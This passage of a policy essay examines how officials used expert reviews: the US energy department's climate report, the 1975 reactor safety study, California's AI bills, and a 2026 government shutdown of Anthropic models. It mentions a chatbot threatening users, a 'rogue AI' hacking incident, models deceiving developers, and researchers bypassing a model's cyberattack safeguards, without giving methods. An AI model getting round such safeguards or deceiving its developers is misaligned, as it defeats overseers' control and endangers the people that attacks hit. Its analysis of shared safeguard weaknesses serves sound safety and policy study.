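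The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, funded their own separate review. Their committee asked whether research since 2009 supported the EPA's original finding, and did not go through Wright's report line by line. It concluded on 17 September that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. The Academies took only about six weeks, less time than Wright's group, so haste alone doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed. But the Academies announced their study in advance, invited evidence from the public and sent the draft to outside reviewers. Republicans in Congress accused them of partisanship.

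The authors replied that they had never meant to write a comprehensive assessment and had chosen subjects they thought other assessments played down, such as the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants. They and Wright said he had no control over their conclusions. Federal employees had commented on the draft, and the department invited public comments after publication. As a critique of mainstream assessments, the report could be selective and still be useful. That defence is weaker for the EPA, which used the report to support a conclusion about the evidence as a whole.

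### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. According to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda*, it wanted to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions while still letting agencies use outside expertise. The Act applies, with some exceptions, when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes people from outside the government to get collective advice. The agency must then:

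- file a charter that sets out the committee's purpose
- choose members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view
- announce meetings and normally open them to the public
- let the public see the committee's records
- protect its advice from improper influence by the agency or by special interests

An official can usually avoid these duties by consulting the same people separately, without asking for a joint view. Balance is also hard to define, since a panel on climate doesn't need as many doubters as supporters of the mainstream view. American judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the balance requirement.

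The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, alleging that the group had met in secret and had no member who accepted the scientific consensus. Wright dissolved the group in early September. His department claimed an exemption for groups that meet only to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young rejected this claim on 17 September (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules*, 2025). A government shutdown then paused the case for part of the autumn.

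In January 2026 the groups published a large collection of the authors' emails and other records, which the government had handed over in the lawsuit. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) describes the emails as full of bias and poor science. That is an opponent's reading, but others can check it against the published records. On 23 January, according to the Climate Litigation Database, Young ordered the government to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report.

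A week later Young declared that the Act had applied to the group. According to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*, the government did not contest the allegations of bias and secrecy, and argued only that dissolving the group had made them moot. Young therefore treated the violations as established and ruled that the department had broken the law. His ruling offers little guidance on what a balanced climate panel would look like, because the two sides never argued that question in detail.

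The victory had little practical effect. Young decided that releasing the records had remedied the harm to the public's right to information, and he left the report in circulation. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside Wright's department had broken the Act, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, a lawyer for the group called on the EPA to withdraw its proposal.

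The EPA instead completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, without relying on Wright's report. It argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to limit vehicle emissions on the grounds that they affect the global climate. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal within a week in the federal appeals court in Washington. Their challenge depends mainly on what the Clean Air Act means, so it could succeed or fail regardless of what judges think of the five authors. The case about the working group is separate. In a case summary dated 8 February, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Tan, Waugh and Yoder (2026) still described that case as ongoing after the January judgment.

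### Balance, openness and a right of reply

Johnson had a defensible reason to consult dissenters, because SAGE's minutes did not show minority views. Wright had one too, because climate scientists, including those who write the international assessments, could share a mistaken assumption. But Johnson's dissenters had to make their case in front of people who disagreed with them, while Wright's dissenters wrote theirs by themselves.

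Johnson's meeting was more balanced, but inviting two speakers from each camp can also mislead an official. Edmunds and McLean presented conclusions that several modelling teams had checked against one another, while Gupta and Heneghan spoke for a much smaller group. An official who gave the two pairs equal weight would have overestimated how evenly scientists were divided.

Neither Johnson nor Wright was open at the time. The papers from Johnson's meeting became public only through the Inquiry, and SAGE's minutes for 21 September were not published until 12 October. The next day Keir Starmer, the leader of the opposition, called for a circuit breaker. The minutes let voters see that Johnson had declined to follow SAGE's advice, but he still resisted until the end of the month. In the American case, the emails became public about six months after the EPA cited the report.

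A right of reply helps only if officials hear the reply before they decide. Gupta's email apparently never reached Johnson. Wright's department accepted public comments on the climate report for a month, but the EPA had already used it, and Wright dissolved the group the day after the comment period ended. The EPA did drop the report from its final reasoning, perhaps because of the criticism, or perhaps because it decided that a purely legal argument was safer in court.

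These three standards separate the cases reasonably well. Azar's meeting failed on balance and on the right of reply, though he announced it publicly. Wright's group failed on all three until critics and a court intervened. Johnson's meeting came closest to a fair hearing, but he was still free not to act on what he heard. The standards also can't be used to judge which scientists were right.

Wright could have held a fair hearing with the same five authors. His department would have had to announce the project, publish the result as a critique and give mainstream scientists time to respond. The EPA would have had to read the critique and the response before issuing its proposal.

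## An official probability of catastrophe: the 1975 reactor study

In October 1975 the US government published a study estimating how likely a nuclear power reactor was to melt down. No commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type had ever melted down, and people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe face a similar lack of cases. The officials who commissioned the study hoped it would reassure the public. Three years later a second group of experts defended its method but found its margin of error far too narrow and its summary misleading.

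### Why the government wanted a number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1957, a government laboratory estimated for the AEC that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts and replied that the chance of such an accident was "exceedingly low", around one in a million a year for each reactor. An update in the mid-1960s raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown larger, and the AEC withheld it from publication.

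*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that earlier attempts to calculate the probability of a major accident had failed. One contractor found that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten million billion. Regulatory staff considered the figures useless.

By 1971 a senator was demanding the unpublished update of the 1957 figures, and a federal court had ordered the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to consider more hazards in its environmental reviews. In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to direct a new study. The AEC's general manager hoped it would make people forget the 1957 figures. Commissioner James Ramey saw the study's value for public relations and added a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers.

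In May 1973, before he had done much of the detailed analysis, Rasmussen won the commissioners' full approval with a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown that seriously harmed public health. That September he told Congress that he expected results "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. He had given his sponsors a public answer before he had the evidence for it, which made an unwelcome finding harder to report, though he did report one.

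### Event trees and fault trees

The study's team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown from past meltdowns, because there had been none in about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). That record was weak evidence that meltdowns were rare. If the true rate had been one meltdown in 200 reactor-years, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none.

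About 60 people therefore worked out the probability from the failures of individual parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes the method, which had these steps:

1. Choose a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimate how often it happens.
2. Draw an event tree, which runs forward in time from that failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works.
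3. Draw a fault tree for each system, which runs backward from the system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.
4. Fill in failure rates from records of pumps, valves and switches, often in other industries, and use engineers' judgement where there are no records.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the paths that end in a melted core.
6. Combine the possible releases of radioactivity with data on weather and population to estimate deaths and damage.

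Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps could then cool the core, but each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and this sequence causes a meltdown once in 10 million reactor-years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire in the cables that feed both. Both pumps then fail about one time in 1,000, so meltdowns are about ten times as frequent. Engineers who assumed that the pumps fail independently would calculate that adding a third pump on the same cables makes the reactor a hundred times safer, but it would hardly help.

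A fire of this kind broke out in March 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, while the team was revising its draft. It disabled several safety systems that should have backed one another up. At the worst point, the only source of fresh cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose. The plant had broken rules on separating cables. The study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

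### The findings and the summary

The team estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years. In their August 1974 draft, they had estimated once in 17,000 years. Wellock reports that such a high probability surprised even Rasmussen, because experts had long talked of one in a million. Small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. But the team concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody soon afterwards, because little radioactivity would escape.

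| Event | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| Meltdown at one reactor | 1 in 20,000 |
| Meltdown at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Meteorite that kills at least 1,000 people in the United States | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Earthquake that kills at least 1,000 people in the United States | 1 in 50 |

The executive summary, a 12-page booklet, opened with the reassuring part of these results. Its charts compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from meteorites, hurricanes and plane crashes, and readers could easily conclude that they had as little to fear from a reactor as from a meteorite.

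The charts showed only deaths soon after an accident. A footnote explained this, but the figures were labelled just "Fatalities". Later, the summary estimated that a severe accident, with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, would cause about 170 cancer deaths a year. If that rate lasted even 20 years, 3,400 people would die. The charts also put recorded deaths, such as those in plane crashes, beside deaths the team had calculated for accidents nobody had seen. The notes gave a margin of error of a factor of five either way, which would put the chance of a meltdown between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

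By the time the final version appeared, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The new agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it still called the study "soundly based and impressive" in its press release.

### Critics in both directions

The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, released its own report on reactor safety in April 1975. Lewis (1975), who had chaired the study group, noted in *Nuclear reactor safety* that reactors had an excellent safety record but that more research was needed to be confident about them. The society's study ran parallel to Rasmussen's. According to Physics Today, the group did not review his work, although it was among those who sent comments.

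The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, argued that the risk of an accident in the early 1980s was over 400 times greater than the study's draft had predicted, according to *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974). But the government's own regulatory staff wrote that the draft's accident probabilities were generally too pessimistic, in a review that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made public.

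The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (1977) then reviewed the final version of the study. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reported that the group's members forecast more than 14,000 deaths from accidents by 2000 if the country built reactors on a large scale, and that Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the work, expected one to three major accidents. The most ambitious plans called for 1,000 large plants, but the United States built only about a tenth as many, so the forecast of deaths was never fairly tested.

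An official who picked whichever of these reviews suited a policy, or took a position midway between them, would not have learned which steps in the calculation were wrong.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear energy, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially over the summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group under Harold Lewis, the physicist who had led the Physical Society's study. The group included past critics and defenders of Rasmussen's study, as well as people who had taken no side. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method, data, statistics and presentation separately, so they could accept some parts and reject others.

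The reviewers found the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they strongly criticized how Rasmussen's team had handled failures with a shared cause. The team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. One rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures spread to all three, the figure would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times as high.

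Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this step "boggles the mind". They thought the team should have given a range instead of a single number. The error in practice may have been smaller than such an arbitrary method would suggest, since an estimate from operating experience put the probability of the whole shutdown system failing at only four to five times the study's figure.

The team also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more without allowing for the extra uncertainty. When analysing the Browns Ferry fire, they treated the failure of four valves as a matter of chance, although the valves failed because they had run out of compressed air. By the same reasoning, a car that ran 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a one in seven chance of running 500 miles on the next.

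But some errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team had given operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved Browns Ferry. Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, and offered no number of their own. They were sure only that the margin of error was "greatly understated". Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

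One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established. The others printed his dissent in footnotes under his initials.

The group also found that outsiders could hardly check the study, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index. A reviewer at one company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. Lewis and colleagues criticized the summary's "soothing tone" and concluded that it described the report poorly.

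This second assessment was more useful than Team B's report on Soviet objectives, partly because its organizers chose people who disagreed and did not ask them to argue for a particular answer. They also had an easier subject, because engineers can check a calculation about control rods, which nobody could do for a claim about what Soviet leaders intended.

### Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979, more than three years after the press release, the NRC accepted the group's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It told staff to send out the study only with the Lewis review attached. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for a decision.

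One official recalled that the decision had a "chilling effect" on staff, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Two months later, a small loss of coolant and operators' mistakes destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had named both as important causes of meltdowns in the body of the 1975 study. This was the study's most useful warning, but the public argument was largely about the summary. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the finding.

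The team had identified this type of accident but had not predicted this one, and nobody can know whether heeding them would have prevented it. The accident also cast doubt on their estimate of the meltdown rate. If American reactors had operated for a combined 500 years or so by then, a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2.5% chance of having seen a meltdown. Even the top of the stated range implied a chance of about 12%. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but this one was consistent with the reviewers' view that the range was too narrow.

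Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gradually revived it. The NRC had a committee of outside experts review a successor study in 1989, and it now counts the method among its most powerful tools. Critics still dispute how well plants apply it. The Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that risk assessments assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed.

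### How far the comparison with AI holds

Rasmussen's team knew what a reactor was made of and had failure records for many of its parts. They also knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, so they could work backward from that event. Nobody has a similar list of parts for an AI catastrophe, or has identified a single event that must happen before any such catastrophe.

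Lewis and colleagues defended using expert judgement for single steps when the experts had experience of that kind of failure. They pointed out that nobody on the team had simply guessed the overall probability of a meltdown. Experts who give a percentage for an AI catastrophe are usually guessing the overall probability, so the success of the reactor method gives little reason to trust their figures.

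The comparison works better for particular safeguards. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks and uses a second model to detect requests that get through. If each misses one harmful request in 100, the company might claim that only one in 10,000 succeeds. But if it trained both models on similar data, the same disguised request may get past both, as one fire can stop two pumps in a reactor. Unlike a fire, attackers will also search for weaknesses the safeguards share, so failure rates measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

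Lewis and colleagues advised analysts with poor data to map the possible sequences of failure, state what they did not know, and give upper and lower bounds only where they could. Officials could use such a map to find safeguards that share a weakness and choose which to strengthen first, but not to decide whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 10%.

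## California's AI bills and the standard of proof

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 to regulate the most powerful AI models, although nobody had an estimate of the danger that scientists on both sides would accept. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence. A year later, after a panel of experts he had appointed reported, he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Meanwhile, researchers argued about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it regulates.

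### The first bill and the scientists who disagreed about it

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which compares the two bills, lists penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state could also have acted on an imminent threat to public safety before a model had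 hurt anyone.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill in a joint letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation, pointing out that it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) names Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, among the bill's prominent critics. She argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also thought its shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify and which many university researchers depend on. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill and thought the catastrophes it was meant to prevent were imaginary.

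Each side accused the other of having something to gain. Li had co-founded an AI company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded an AI testing company that might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks gave up his stake. Both sides should have disclosed these interests.

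### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even when it performed basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which seems to mean a study of how fast AI's abilities are growing and where they are heading. He didn't say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a similar bill.

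These reasons imply different faults in the bill, which was too narrow if small models can be dangerous but went too far if the evidence was too weak. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Newsom wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, yet vetoed a bill whose main effect would have been to make the biggest developers write, publish and follow protocols of their own choosing. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while legislators could still amend the bill.

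When he announced the veto, Newsom said Li and other researchers would help the state develop a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### How much evidence a rule needs

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth flight after nine successful ones.

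Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They invite readers to guess the sources of three unlabelled quotations. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a letter in which members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, opposed SB 1047. The resemblance proves little, because people also ask for evidence when a danger really is doubtful.

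Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is also a reason to pass process rules at once, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules and found that by February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute.

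Opponents of early regulation reply that rules based on speculation also do harm. Lofgren and her colleagues saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and feared that the bill would weaken American competitiveness. If Li was right about open models, the bill would have hurt universities and small companies to prevent a danger that might not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor consider probabilities of AI catastrophe meaningless and oppose acting on such speculative estimates. Paperwork also takes companies time and money, and it does little good if nobody at the state has the expertise to understand it.

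The evidence needed to justify a rule depends on what the rule costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $20 million a year and would prevent one such disaster in fifty is worth having if the annual chance of a disaster is above 1%. A release ban that costs $5 billion a year and would prevent half of such disasters is worth having only if the chance is above 10%. Officials may also learn from the reports whether the chance is closer to 1% or 10%.

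Rishi Bommasani, Li and fifteen others took a middle position in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote. They wrote that policymakers should demand strong evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. They proposed cataloguing the risks, studying how much AI adds to each, cataloguing possible policies, and agreeing in advance which policy would suit which circumstances. Casper and colleagues found these steps too vague for anyone to tell when they were complete. They also complained that five of the seventeen authors, including Li, had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. But they did not dispute that a costly ban needs more support than a duty to report.

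### The panel and its report

Newsom asked three people to lead the expert group: Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Bommasani and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article worked on the report, so the middle position was well represented. The group also sought criticism from Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and from Narayanan, all of whom reviewed the draft.

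The group published its draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published that June and said that evidence of danger had grown since the draft. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, though the group called such testing immature and wanted outsiders to check it.

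The report rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage. Like Casper and colleagues, the panel drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew more about the dangers than they told the public. It recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting incidents, but it did not endorse any bill or give a probability of catastrophe.

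Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers implies that Newsom should have given more weight to Li's agreement that the evidence of danger had grown than to the same statement from Bengio. Her agreement on disclosure was less surprising, because people who disagree about the size of a risk can easily agree to collect more information about it.

### What reached the statute book

Senator Scott Wiener used the report as the basis for revising SB 53. He announced the change in July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the panel in its opening findings.

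| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers or models | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Computing power only as a first filter; avoid ordinary measures of company size | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; ability to shut down | No release ban proposed | Developers publish their own safety framework and must follow it |
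| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | None proposed | $1 million per violation |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September to meet opponents' concerns, although the panel had stressed independent checks. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the bill's duties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

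Both sides quoted the panel. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill put the panel's "trust but verify" principle into practice. Business groups that wanted further changes quoted the panel's warning against thresholds based on company size, since a small developer can build a dangerous model. The bill's revenue threshold did conflict with the report.

### How the law has worked

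Large developers must now report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The office's first public summary is due in January 2027, so outsiders can't yet see how many reports it has received.

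The definition soon proved too narrow. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not applied to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. A reporting system will miss many of the warning signs it is supposed to reveal if companies have to report only after serious harm. Legislators had narrowed some categories to actual harm in the late amendments. The panel bears some responsibility too, because it had advised the state to start with a tightly defined set of harms so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones.

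Whistleblower protection has similar gaps. The law covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors such as outside testers. The panel had suggested considering wider coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

After the hacking incidents, Newsom issued an order on 18 September that LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that he asked agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks, shutdown controls and wider incident reporting. On 18 November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s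 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Was the process fair, accurate and influential?

The panel was much more open than the group that wrote the US energy secretary's climate report in 2025. It published a draft, invited comments and explained its changes. But Newsom put Li, a known critic of SB 1047, in charge without appointing an equally prominent supporter of the bill to work beside her. The panel's report lists her Stanford affiliation but not her company, and it summarizes objections without naming who made them. Newsom also applied his standard unevenly. He had faulted SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, yet he signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold.

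The panel's warning that models might escape their developers' control has held up well so far. The hacking incident that exposed the gap in SB 53 involved one of the largest developers, rather than the small, specialized models Newsom had worried about. This does not settle whether Bengio or LeCun is right about the risk of catastrophe.

The report clearly influenced the text of SB 53, but it is harder to tell whether Li's presence made the bill acceptable. The legislature had passed both bills, so Newsom was the one who needed persuading. He would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on advice he had commissioned. In its letter, Anthropic credits the panel but also praises SB 53 for replacing the first bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" with disclosure.

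The votes suggest that the bill's content mattered more than the panel's authority. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 before Wiener added the panel's disclosure rules. The final version, which included those rules and had the panel's authority behind it, passed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Several business groups still opposed it or demanded changes. New York's legislature, which had no part in Newsom's panel, passed a similar disclosure bill before California did, with penalties of up to $30 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted such laws.

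SB 53's narrower scope therefore probably explains most of the difference. The bill dropped SB 1047's release ban, shutdown rule and audits, which would have burdened developers most. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed a bill with those provisions if Li's panel had recommended them.

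## The US government and AI assessments, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful AI models, a day after hearing that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. California's law, by contrast, requires developers to report most incidents only after serious harm. Also in June, federal officials began moving tests of AI's hacking abilities into a classified process, and reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing evaluations. In October President Trump created a task force on AI, which has asked a council of mostly technology executives to assess the risks.

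Journalists have reconstructed most of these decisions from accounts by unnamed officials and company insiders, who usually favored one side. Outsiders can read the executive order, Anthropic's statement and letters from members of Congress, but not the technical evidence.

### Amazon's warning

Anthropic introduced its Mythos models in April 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the models can find previously unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic thought the models too dangerous for general release, so it first offered access to 12 American technology and finance companies, which could use Mythos to repair weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

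Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass those safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. The officials acted only against Anthropic's models, although two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

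The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreigner could use them, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. According to an unnamed official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Lutnick told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the shutdown was the aim.

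Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, officials had good reason to take Amazon's warning seriously, because an investor normally gains nothing by hurting a company it partly owns. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and nobody has established whether Jassy expected a shutdown.

At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to the unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Axios did not name these companies or report whether they had tested the model themselves. If they had only heard about Amazon's report, their calls added almost no evidence to it, as Goldman's example of the guru's followers shows, even though six warnings sound much stronger than one.

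### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic made much of its case publicly, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The administration's case comes mostly from unnamed officials, many of them quoted in Axios' *They screwed us*.

| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's release | Anthropic failed to "honor" a new executive order on AI security | Anthropic notified the government several times and had its explicit approval |
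| Response to the warning | Anthropic dismissed the problem, and officials spent hours trying to get it to withdraw the model | Anthropic never refused to fix the problem; a call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to act and no details |
| The bypass | It opened up dangerous abilities in models more powerful than any rival's | It exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find |
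| Foreign access to Mythos | Anthropic gave access to an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party | Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company when officials asked |

Some of these claims are compatible. Officials may have accepted Fable's release and then changed their minds when Amazon called. Anthropic may have been right about Amazon's findings but still seemed dismissive to people who were frightened by them.

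Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her opinion is weaker evidence than one from a reviewer both sides had picked. A group of experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Danny Jenkins, who heads another security company, told Herrera and Nolan that he had got a less powerful Anthropic model to carry out a complete ransomware attack in a demonstration. His example supports Anthropic's claim that Fable was not unusual, but it also supports Jassy's worry about frontier models in general.

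Axios reported that Anthropic had enlisted an expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". An expert's politics can justify checking their claims more carefully, but officials could have checked these claims directly by trying the same requests on other models.

Anthropic said it had compared Fable with other models and found that some, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what Amazon had demonstrated. Such a comparison helps show how much danger Fable adds. Suppose Amazon's researchers had sent Fable 100 requests for help with an attack and received 20 useful answers. If a rival model already on sale gave 19 useful answers to the same requests, losing access to Fable would barely hinder attackers, but if it gave only two, Fable would have added a real danger.

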